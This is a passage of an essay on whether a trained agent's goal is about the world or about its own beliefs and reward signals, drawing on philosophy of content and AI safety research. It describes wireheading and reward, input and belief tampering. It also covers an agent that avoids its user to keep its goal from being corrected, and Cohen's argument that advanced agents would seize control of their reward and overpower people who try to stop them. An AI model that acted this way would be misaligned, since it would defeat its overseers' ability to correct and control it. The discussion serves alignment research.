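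Nicholas Shea's theory combines information with function. Roughly, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it best explains how the system does its task, and feedback during learning can determine what the task is. Shea defines this correlation by conditional probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The theory fits trained agents well. D correlates with the diamond, and that correlation explains how the agent keeps coming out of the right room. The theory's weak point is that the agent's task can be described in more than one way. If the task was to fetch diamonds, D is about diamonds, but if it was to collect reward, D's correlation with whatever triggers the reward could explain the agent's success equally well.

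All the teleological theories face the Swampman objection, which is that a creature with no history of selection could apparently still have thoughts. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters, 2014) traces the objection to Donald Davidson and argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious, as several defenders of the theories do, doesn't answer it. The case is less fictitious for software, because an engineer can write weights directly into a network. If a handmade copy of the diamond agent behaved identically, it would be odd to say that only the original's variables were about anything.

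According to **interpretationist theories**, a system has whichever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does, regardless of causes or history. Chalmers (2025) gives the central principle in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*: roughly, a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true. The usual objection is that too many interpretations satisfy this principle. If the diamond agent's beliefs were true, its actions would get it a diamond, but they would also make it believe that it has one, so it could be interpreted as desiring either.

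Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about how detailed a goal is. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece or any piece, and it might or might not still run if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. They see no general way to tell from behaviour whether the mouse's goal has n conditions or those n plus one more. An interpretationist can reply that the mouse's dispositions in untried situations count too. That narrows the range of possible goals, but it also means that two agents that have acted identically all their lives may have different goals.

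Most of this debate concerns states that work like beliefs, but it also applies to goals when an agent uses the same variable to predict outcomes and to score them. Even then, it doesn't settle whether the agent's goal refers to the world or to its own representations, because a sophisticated agent may have one variable for whether it has the diamond and another for whether it will *believe* that it has the diamond. Under a good theory of content, the first could refer to a diamond and the second to the agent's own future state. The agent's goal depends on which of them its evaluator scores.

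### An agent that has never left a simulation

Chalmers calls the general project "propositional interpretability". A propositional attitude is a stance, such as believing or wanting, toward a proposition, such as "there has been an earthquake". A network with an active concept of earthquakes could represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about, and the difference matters greatly, so detecting the concept isn't enough. The ideal tool would be a "thought log" listing all of a system's important attitudes as they changed.

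Chalmers divides methods for identifying a state's content into those based on information (what in the world the state correlates with) and those based on use (what the state leads the system to do). Information-based methods work well for perception but badly for ideas like democracy. Use-based methods handle abstract ideas better but often fail to single out one content. Many philosophers now combine the two approaches. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal and teleological theories of content.

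Some people doubt that AI systems have beliefs or desires, so Chalmers uses a broader category that doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. In his later paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way interpretationists define a belief, but only as a stipulation, not as a theory of real belief. This definition lets researchers describe an AI system's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind, but it inherits the interpretationist's problem of too many interpretations.

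Reference may also depend on where an agent lives. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. When people there say "water", they are talking about that liquid, even if nothing inside their heads differs from what is inside ours. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam applied this to a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat, wired to a computer that feeds it experiences. When the brain thinks "tree", it isn't thinking about trees, because it has never had any contact with one, even indirectly. If the thought refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer produces the brain's tree experiences.

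Many AI agents start out having encountered objects only as records in a program. For example, the maze-solver that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied has only encountered cheese as a record in a game program. By Putnam's reasoning, its cheese variable refers to that record. The record lies outside the agent, so a goal about it is still directed at the world, although that world is only the game.

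Now suppose developers train the diamond agent entirely in simulation and then install it in a robot in a real hallway. On a causal theory based on present surroundings, D now refers to real diamonds. On a theory based on training history, D's function is still to track the simulator's records, so the robot is wrong every time it "sees" a diamond. Chalmers suggests avoiding this problem by using narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. An interpreter could replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here", and "diamond" with something like "the glittering thing around here", which fits both the simulated diamond and the real one. Narrow content depends on the agent's internal states but isn't about them, so using it doesn't make the agent's goal representation-directed.

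### What training leaves open

Training doesn't settle what a goal variable refers to either, as the agent that ignored the coin shows. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent had learned to run to the right.

Even "run right" was a hypothesis, because each level ended at a tall wall and the agent might have been heading for the wall. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues favoured running right. They also found that the network's actor, which chooses the moves, had learned a direction, while its critic, which predicts future reward, had learned to value a location. What the network's goal refers to therefore depends on which of these two parts is meant.

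In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were equally consistent with seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so the preference for yellow came from the network's own tendencies.

More varied training helps an agent learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. This worked because reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level then earned different rewards. But some alternative goals earn the same reward as the intended one throughout training, however varied it is.

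Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* gives the example of an AI system meant to build bridges. You could train a classifier to recognise successful bridge-building in camera footage and have the system aim for a high score from the classifier. The system could then fool the classifier with a video of a bridge. To prevent this through training, you would have to think of every such trick in advance.

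In a better plan, which Demski calls model-utility learning, the system learns a model of the world only by predicting what it will observe. Separately, it learns a classifier that takes the model's state as input and classifies it by whether it contains a properly built bridge. Like the belief-based rewards of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, this should remove the motive to fool the camera.

People have to label the training examples, and those people are part of the world that the system is modelling. So the classifier could learn "a bridge", or it could learn "one of the situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system". The second hypothesis fits the data at least as well as the first, and better if the labellers ever made a mistake. Extra examples can't rule it out, because people have to label those too, and the second hypothesis fits whatever label they choose.

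The problem is worse for a classifier than for a frog. Millikan can explain a frog's success by the presence of food, because retinal patterns don't feed frogs, but a classifier succeeds in training by matching labels. If history determines content, the classifier's history supports the wrong content, the label rather than the thing labelled, or at least doesn't rule it out.

Networks may well often learn "a bridge" because it is the simpler idea and they tend to learn simple things, but this is an assumption about how networks learn, and the labels are not evidence for it. Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up examples from worlds where nobody is labelling anything. That would separate the hypotheses, but the system would have to explain its own models in terms that people could understand. Demski later makes the more general point that feedback on a system's outputs can't distinguish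 a system that has learned the intended concept from one that has learned to model the feedback process.

### When the variable disappears

An agent that keeps learning may replace its world model with one that lacks a variable its goal depends on, even if that variable had a clear referent. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model treats as real. In de Blanc's example, an agent believes in classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and needs a new way to tell whether one state is better than another.

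One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent may learn to manipulate its inputs. An agent whose goal concerns its own beliefs is also vulnerable to the crisis. If the new model has no variable for "diamond in hand", the agent can no longer form that belief.

De Blanc's proposal is to translate. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old model, O₀. If a function φ turns each state of the new model, O₁, into a state of the old one, the agent can score a new state by translating it back and applying U:

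U_new(s) = U(φ(s))

In practice φ gives a probability for each old state. To find it, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc picks the translations that minimize the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

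In the test case, the agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's program matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and the new middle square about half to the second old square and half to the third. The rightmost square therefore kept a utility of 1 and the others got 0, which is what most people would expect.

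This was an easy case because the agent could see when it had reached the right end, which did much to identify the goal square. An agent can't tell a real diamond from a perfect fake by observation. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it works only for a certain class of models and is too slow for large ones.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post suggests avoiding the crisis altogether by having the agent start with a basic picture of the world that it never gives up, and consider only hypotheses that come with a translation into that picture. Its goal then makes sense whatever it learns, but it must always fit the world into the original picture. Model-utility learning is a third approach, in which the system keeps the original labelled examples and learns a new classifier for each new model, but this brings back the problem with the labels.

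Sometimes no translation will be faithful. Demski illustrates this with the ghost example. Imagine that you and nearly everyone you know live to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and that this is how you explain why you should be honest and not murder your relatives. Then you learn that ghosts don't exist. You might keep all the same values without the explanation. You might drop every value you justified by ghosts and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you might try to work out what you would have valued if you had never believed in ghosts. Demski thinks you would need philosophical help to choose, because your old values don't determine which option is right.

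A commenter on the post doubted that this matters much for real minds, because most of a person's motives, such as protecting their family, don't depend on the ghost variable and wouldn't change. That seems right for people, and perhaps for networks with many loosely connected motives. The argument is less reassuring for an agent whose whole goal depends on one variable.

### Goals with no determinate referent

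All this suggests that there may be no fact about what the agent's goal refers to, a possibility that neither reading allows for. Frances Egan, a philosopher of mind, holds that no existing informational or teleological theory picks out contents as precise as people usually assume. Egan made the remark in a discussion of *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, and one could take it as a reason to keep looking for a better theory.

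Bergman concludes instead that some contents really are indeterminate. Philosophers who have studied the frog for decades can't agree on what a correct theory should say about it, let alone on which theory is correct. They reasonably want the content to make sense of the frog's behaviour, which favours "food", and to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". Bergman thinks the best explanation of the deadlock is that the frog's state has several contents of slightly different kinds, and that nothing makes one of them the real one.

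This indeterminacy has limits. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but a man with a full head of hair is definitely not bald. Likewise, nobody thinks that the frog's state represents distant helicopters. Bergman also expects representations used in reasoning to have more definite contents. If the diamond agent's D only ever sends it through a door, there is little reason to say that D refers to diamonds rather than glass. If the agent also infers from D that the thing in its hand will scratch a window, and revises D when it doesn't, the case that D refers to diamonds is much stronger.

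If D is indeterminate between a diamond and a glittering stone, the agent still has a world-directed goal, though an imprecise one. Indeterminacy matters more for the two readings when the goal is indeterminate between having a diamond and believing that it has one. A goal isn't necessarily indeterminate in this way just because training never separated the two. The coin agent's training never separated the coin from the end of the level, yet the agent ran right fairly consistently once they were in different places. The diamond agent may likewise have a stable tendency to refuse a headset that shows it an imaginary diamond, even if it has never been offered one. But if it would accept or refuse depending on small details of the offer, with no pattern to its choices, there may be no definite answer to which of the two goals it has, just as there may be none to exactly how many hairs a man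 must lose to be bald.

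## When an agent would wirehead

An agent that puts on the headset to see a diamond it doesn't have is wireheading, because it gets a high evaluation by interfering with whatever produces the evaluation. Offering an agent the chance to wirehead is not a reliable test of whether its goal is representation-directed, because its choice also depends on how it scores its plans and on what it knows about itself.

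### Ways to tamper

An agent can tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves. A capable agent could use this bug to raise its score directly. They also imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, containing a reward function that always returns the maximum reward.

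An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false inputs. In another example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, so it stops driving.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) adds belief tampering as a form of wireheading. Its example is a cleaning robot that gets more reward the tidier it believes the room to be. Blocking its view of the room won't increase its reward, but if it can edit its memory, it could insert the belief that the room is spotless. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as evidence of a spotless room.

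Wireheading differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly specified task. In the standard example, a program meant to win a boat race kept circling one spot to collect a stray reward and never finished. The reward function worked as written and received accurate information, but its designers had specified the wrong objective. The behaviour is also weak evidence about what the program's goal referred to, since the program may have been pursuing the actual objects on the course.

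The boundary between wireheading and specification gaming isn't sharp. Everitt and colleagues count faking the inputs as a kind of specification gaming, because the reward function then rewards something its designers didn't intend. Majha and colleagues' conjecture that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' goals is one or the other seems too strong. The agent that ran past the coin did neither, since it gave up a reward that its designers had specified correctly.

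### Which evaluator scores the plan

Suppose the diamond agent finds a button that rewrites its evaluator, rather than its beliefs, so that every situation gets the top score of 1. Pressing it would still leave the agent without a diamond. The agent's present evaluator scores that outcome 0, while the rewritten one would score it 1, and the agent could use either score to decide whether to press the button.

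Everitt and colleagues express the difference with one subscript. Let R(S_t; Θ) be the reward for state S_t under a reward function with parameters Θ. An agent choosing an action at time k could maximise the expected value of either of these sums over future times t:

- Later evaluator: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)
- Present evaluator: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

The first sum uses the reward function in place at time t, which the agent may have changed by then. The second always uses the function in place when the agent chooses, which it can no longer change.

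Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward functions. In his solution, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. Daniel Dewey discussed the same method in 2011. Everitt and colleagues call agents that use it current-reward-function agents.

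An agent that uses its present evaluator has no motive to rewrite it, but may still want to fake the evaluator's inputs. If the evaluator scores camera images, it will give a high score to a predicted image of a fake diamond. Whether the agent would tamper therefore also depends on what it applies the evaluator to. The table shows which kinds of tampering would raise the diamond agent's score.

| What the agent scores | Rewrite the evaluator | Fake the camera image | Overwrite its beliefs |
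|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted world, with the present evaluator | No | No | No |
| Predicted images, with the present evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Predicted later beliefs, with the present evaluator | No | No, if it knows the image is fake | Yes |
| Predicted output of the later evaluator | Yes | Yes, if that evaluator reads images | Yes, if that evaluator reads beliefs |

### Rocks, diamonds and a correction

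Everitt and colleagues work through the consequences in a version of their grid where the agent can change its own reward function. At each step, the agent's reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each θ is either +1 or −1, and the agent flips one by stepping on a particular tile. If the agent passes through the tile where the user is, the user sets θ_diamond to +1 and θ_rock to −1, as the designers intended. The values start out reversed, so at first the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

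A standard reward-maximising agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. One rock and one diamond in the goal area are worth 1 − 1 = 0 under the original settings but 2 under the new ones.

A current-reward-function agent has no such motive, but what it does depends on whether it plans around its own future changes. An agent that does, and whose present reward function favours rocks, foresees that meeting the user would make it want diamonds and stop gathering rocks. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone and gathers rocks. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals for this reason.

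Now suppose the agent ignores such changes and plans each step as if it will always want what it wants now. It has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles. It sets off to fetch rocks, passes the user and ends up gathering diamonds. Such an agent can act inconsistently, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them, but it doesn't resist correction.

Everitt and colleagues count the rock-gathering agent's walking around the user as tampering, because it stops the reward function from becoming what the designers intended. But the agent's goal is about actual rocks, and it avoids the user in order to gather them. So interfering with the reward process doesn't prove that an agent's goal is about its own internal representations.

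The agent that ends up with diamonds isn't trying to find out what its designers want either, and gets the user's correction only because the user is on its route. Everitt and colleagues describe another design, which treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's correction as evidence about it. An agent with this design goes to the user first if it trusts the user.

These results depend on assumptions about the reward function. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that plans around its own future changes may also alter its reward function just to see how the user reacts, if it would learn something useful about the world from the reaction.

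### Where a learned goal comes from

In all these designs, a programmer decides how the agent scores its plans. Nobody decides this for a network that learns its goals, so the question is how training tends to make such a network score its plans.

Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers agents that plan with a learned world model and learn from experience which outcomes are desirable. Such an agent can't ask its reward function how it would score an imagined future. It can only observe the rewards it actually gets. A simple updating procedure then adjusts how desirable various concepts in its world model are, in proportion to the prediction error:

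δ = reward received − reward predicted

When an unexpected reward arrives, the procedure may give credit to whatever the agent is thinking about. That could be the reward signal itself, but Byrnes gives two reasons why it often won't be. The first is that if credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the surprise, the reward signal arrives too late to get much of it.

The other reason is that once an agent has a good predictor of a reward, later predictors of the same reward tend not to become desirable. Suppose a child learns early on that eating candy gives a reward of 1, and the thought of eating candy comes to predict exactly 1. The prediction error δ is then 0, and the updating stops. Years later, the child learns that certain brain signals accompany the same reward. The thought of those signals predicts the reward just as well, but there is no error left to make it desirable.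 Psychologists call this effect blocking.

Byrnes also mentions that the updating procedure may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas, which would make a goal about observations more likely. Blocking also requires the first predictor to be accurate. If having a diamond predicted reward only 95% of the time and the reward signal predicted it every time, the remaining errors could gradually lead the updating procedure to credit the signal.

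Byrnes therefore regards wireheading as possible but not inevitable. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, where the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong drive, where it wants nothing else. Byrnes expects the weak kind, which is roughly what people have, since they like to feel good but nearly always care about other things too.

### Is reward the target?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is processing information about trash and bins, so the resulting training update strengthens the computations that get trash into bins.

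If the robot later works out what the button does, its existing goal determines whether it presses the button. Pressing the button would train the robot to press it more, and the robot would then put away less trash. So a robot that cares about putting trash away has a reason not to press it.

Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their aim.

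A robot that presses its reward button by accident early in training may still learn to keep pressing it. Turner's original argument concerned methods that adjust an agent's policy directly, without a planner that predicts reward, so it may not apply to agents that have one. Language models have also read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner has since acknowledged this last point, but still expects that ordinary training won't produce agents that put reward first.

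*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a much more worrying conclusion about agents that have to learn their goal from what they observe. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may infer that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute that inference.

In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a computer gives the agent that number as its reward. The agent can attribute its past rewards to the number on the box (Cohen's "distal" model) or to the number the camera records (the "proximal" model). To find out which model is correct, it holds paper showing a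 different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent adopts the proximal model and tries to control what the camera records for as long as possible.

Since the box is always right, a better task specification wouldn't help. The argument does need six premises, each of which someone could reject:

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.* Cohen's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and has to work out what scores points in each one. A network that stops learning after training might just go on pursuing whatever it has already learned to pursue. Cohen replies that such agents will be of limited use, because some valuable tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes.

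2. *The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.* Cohen says this doesn't have to be true and has designed an agent for which it is false, but expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way.

3. *The agent doesn't begin with a strong bias toward the distal model.* Cohen thinks this fails for a chess program, for which "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth. One of the interviewers suggests creating a similar bias by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. Enough complications of this kind might rule the proximal model out, and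 Cohen would like people to investigate that.

4. *Experiments are cheap.* Holding up a piece of paper costs little. But if an agent cares only about its next five rewards, even a short experiment may cost more than it's worth.

5. *Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control over its reward.* This could fail if designers restrict what the agent can affect. Cohen suggests sealing the agent in with the person who rewards it, and having it care only about rewards it gets before that person leaves.

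6. *A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people who tried to stop it.* A weaker agent would expect them to switch it off, so tampering would be a poor way to get reward over the long run.

The last two premises concern whether tampering would succeed. If only the first four held, the agent would still want to control its reward but might never try to do so.

I think the main disagreement between Turner and Cohen is about what the experiment with the paper would teach an agent.

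Suppose the box displays 0.4 and the agent holds a paper that reads 1 in front of the camera. The agent gets a reward of 1, which refutes the theory that reward always equals the number on the box. An agent trying to get reward should now try to control what the camera sees, but an agent that wants the world to be good learns only that the camera can be fooled, which gives it no reason to do so.

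Cohen's conclusion therefore follows only if the agent takes reward to determine what its goal is. Cohen regards this as partly a matter of wording. On this view, "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent if it is completely convinced. But a single experiment could lead an agent that is open to evidence to give up the belief, without giving it any reason to give up the desire.

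Cohen also responds to the comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution is slow and learns only from what actually happens, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a world model could test an agent on imagined situations like that and correct any goal that had only correlated with reward. This is a good reason to expect fewer accidental goals in future agents. But if the imagined situations include successful tampering, the algorithm may also train the agent to tamper.

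De Font Reaulx proposes a third position for natural agents. On this view, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", and the mind tries to increase that quantity rather than the signal. Such an agent would learn from reward, as Cohen says, but a signal it had faked would give it no evidence about basic value.

Cohen's argument is most convincing for agents that plan to get future reward and keep using reward to work out what to do, while Turner's is most convincing for networks that acquire a goal in training before they can represent the reward process. Many agents may fall in between, and experiments on language models have begun to measure what these models do.

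### What wireheading requires

For an agent to wirehead deliberately, three things have to be true:

- It has a self-model, meaning that its world model covers its own evaluator, inputs or beliefs and predicts how its actions would change them.
- It has a tampering option.
- Its evaluator gives the tampered outcome a higher score than the honest alternatives.

An agent also has to plan far enough ahead to discover that it can wirehead. Majha and colleagues simulated reward-seeking agents in small grids where one tile dispensed reward and another tampered with the agent. In one version, the tampering tile replaced the agent's reward with the largest number the software could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agents didn't always discover this tile's effect, but they wireheaded consistently once the researchers let them plan far enough ahead.

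If an agent lacks a self-model or a way to tamper, its not wireheading is little or no evidence about its goal. Suppose you think world-directed and representation-directed goals are equally likely, and that an agent with a world-directed goal would never tamper. If an agent with a representation-directed goal would tamper 90% of the time, then seeing the agent pass up one chance to tamper should raise your confidence in a world-directed goal from 50% to about 91%. If it would notice the option and take it only 10% of the time, your confidence should rise to only about 53%. If the agent has no way to tamper, your confidence should stay at 50%, no matter how many diamonds it fetches.

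An agent's refusal to tamper is better evidence about its goals if the agent understands the tampering option, but it is evidence only against goals that the option would satisfy. For example, an agent that declines to fake its camera image could still have a goal about its own beliefs.

An agent may also decline to wirehead out of caution. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that considers its most probable world models, enough to cover, say, 95% of its beliefs, and judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will, with high probability, avoid causing certain kinds of event that have never happened before. If nobody had ever tampered with its reward, such an agent might never try, even though it is designed only to pursue reward. The ideal version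 of the agent would take too much computation to build.

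## Why following an edited belief fits both readings

An agent's choice about tampering can reveal something about its goal because tampering makes its beliefs differ from the facts. A short calculation shows that an agent's response to a belief edit is less revealing, even though the edit has the same effect.

### Two goals, one ranking

Call the diamond agent W if its goal is world-directed and R if its goal is representation-directed. Agents W and R have the same world model and the same current belief state b. They also agree about which outcomes are good: U(s) is 1 if the agent has the diamond in state s and 0 if it doesn't. Let S_T be the state of the world at some later time T, and B_T the agent's belief state at that time. The agents score an action a like this:

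- Agent W: E_b[U(S_T) | a]
- Agent R: E_b[V(B_T) | a], where V(β) = Σ β(s) U(s)

The subscript b means the agent computes the average using its current belief. V(β) is the expected utility according to a later belief β, and here it equals the agent's later confidence that it has the diamond. So W ranks actions by how likely they are to get the agent the diamond, and R ranks them by how confident the agent expects to be afterwards that it has the diamond.

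Now suppose the agent will reach B_T by correct conditioning. That is, it will remember what it did, collect some evidence e and update b by Bayes' rule. Its later confidence will then be E_b[U(S_T) | a, e]. It doesn't yet know what e will be, so it averages over the possibilities:

E_b[V(B_T) | a] = E_b[ E_b[U(S_T) | a, e] | a ] = E_b[U(S_T) | a]

The last step uses the law of total expectation. If you average within each group of possibilities, and then average the results weighted by how likely each group is, you get the overall average. The two agents therefore give every action the same score and make the same choices.

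Suppose that fetching the diamond succeeds with probability 0.8 and that the agent's camera is right with probability 0.9. The agent will see a diamond in its hand with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and its confidence that it has the diamond will rise to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. With probability 0.26 it will see an empty hand, and its confidence will fall to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. Its expected confidence is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8, which is also its chance of getting the diamond. A better camera would move the two confidence levels further apart without changing the expected confidence.

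This equality is a standard tool for planning under uncertainty. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) convert a problem with hidden states into one whose states are the agent's beliefs. The reward for an action is then its average reward across the hidden states, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. They acknowledge that the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing" that things are going well, but consider this harmless because the agent updates its beliefs with a correct model, so its beliefs match the true probabilities. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines rewards over beliefs in the same way.

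Although a correct model matters for how well the agent does, W and R will choose alike even if their shared belief b is completely wrong, as long as each expects to update correctly by its own standards.

The equality also holds for outcomes the agent will never observe. Wentworth gives the example of wanting someone who went missing ten years ago to be living a happy life, even though you may never find out. Suppose you could do something that raises the chance of this from 0.5 to 0.6, and no news will ever reach you. You would remember having done it, so your later confidence would be 0.6 too. Agent R therefore has as much reason to do it as agent W. Acting to make such an outcome more likely doesn't prove that someone cares about more than their own beliefs, although people often take concern for things they will never see as proof of this.

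### What an edit changes

In the two-room experiment, the agent starts 90% sure that the diamond is on the left, and the experimenter's edit makes it 90% sure that the diamond is on the right. If opening the correct door always gets the diamond, the edit raises both agent W's and agent R's scores for the right-hand door from 0.1 to 0.9. The edit replaces b with the new belief in both formulas, and the two scores are equal for any starting belief, including a planted false one.

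The agent's next steps don't help distinguish W from R either. It opens the right-hand door, finds an empty room and updates its belief. If the rules allow a second try, both W and R will now open the left-hand door.

Weaker edits don't distinguish W from R either. Ehrlich and colleagues blended a true belief state with a counterfactual one in different proportions, and their networks made correspondingly intermediate predictions. If an experimenter blended the diamond agent's beliefs so that it was 50% sure of each room, W and R would both score each door 0.5.

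Editing a belief lets an observer know what the agent believes, which can rule out many goals. If the agent believes that the diamond is on the right and the exit is on the left, its choice of door is evidence about which it wants. As *General agents contain world models* explains, methods for inferring goals from behaviour use the agent's policy together with a world model. But W and R have the same policy, world model and beliefs, so an observer who knew all of these still couldn't tell whether the agent was W or R. This problem doesn't arise in the paper, because it defines goals by states of the environment and the agent's actions, which excludes R's goal from the start.

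### What breaks the equality

Subtracting agent W's score from agent R's gives

E_b[V(B_T) − U(S_T) | a]

This difference is how overconfident the agent now expects to be later if it takes action a. An agent that expects to update correctly can't also expect to be overconfident, so the difference is zero. To tell W from R by their choices, you need an action for which the difference isn't zero, or a version of R that values something other than confidence in success.

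The most obvious case is an action that corrupts the agent's later belief, such as pressing the button that overwrites its beliefs. Suppose the agent can either fetch the diamond as before or tamper with itself. Tampering would leave it 99% confident that it has the diamond, but with only a 5% chance of actually having it.

| Plan | Chance of having the diamond (agent W's score) | Expected later confidence (agent R's score) |
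|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tamper | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Agent W fetches the diamond, while agent R tampers only if it is confident enough that tampering will work. If tampering works with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent with an accurate confidence of 0.05, R's score for tampering is 0.99q + 0.05(1 − q). This exceeds the 0.8 score for fetching only if q is above about 0.8, so a version of R that was 70% sure tampering would work would fetch the diamond like W.

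Agent R scores the belief it will actually have. An agent that judged the outcome by its present beliefs would score tampering at 0.05 and, like Agent W, would fetch. Everitt and colleagues argue that a belief-based agent that plans with its present predictive model in this way has no motive to influence its later models, as long as its reward function stays fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions.

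Forgetting can break the equality without giving the agent any false information. Suppose the agent packs a box, sends it away and later forgets what it put inside. It does remember that about 80% of the boxes it packs contain a real diamond, so it will be 80% confident about this one whatever it packs. Agent W scores packing the diamond at 1 and packing glass at 0. Agent R scores both at 0.8 and will pack the glass if that is any easier. (If it did this regularly and knew it, it would come to expect glass, so the trick depends on a later self that doesn't know its own habits.)

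R's score differs from W's here because the agent forgets its action. If it forgot only what it had seen but remembered the plan it had followed, its confidence would return to the average for that plan, and the two scores would still be equal. Forgetting only bad news, however, would raise its expected confidence unless it later allowed for the gaps in its memory.

The equality also assumes that the agent will still exist. Suppose the goal is for a museum to have the diamond. The agent can carry it there, with an 80% chance of success, or send it by a machine that has a 95% chance of delivering it but will destroy the agent. Agent W sends the diamond by machine. If Agent R does the same, it will have no later belief to score, so its choice depends on the value it gives to having no belief. If that value is zero, R carries the diamond itself. Most jobs don't get done if the agent doing them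 is gone, so an agent with either kind of goal will usually avoid destruction. Avoiding it is evidence of a representation-directed goal only when the job would go better without the agent.

The last exception arises if R values certainty. The proof works because V is linear in the belief, so V's average over possible later beliefs equals its value for the average belief. A reward for certainty isn't linear. Under the one Molloy describes, a belief of 0.8 in one of two possibilities scores 0.6, and being sure of either scores 1. Suppose an agent has finished its task, is 80% confident that it has the diamond, and can do nothing more about it. Agent W's expected utility is 0.8 whether or not it looks in its hand, so it has no reason to go to any trouble to look. An agent that wanted certainty would expect looking to raise its score from 0.6 to 1.

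An agent can also have both kinds of motive. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) defines a robot's reward as the sum of a term for its belief and a term for the state of the world, with the second term weighted by a number α.

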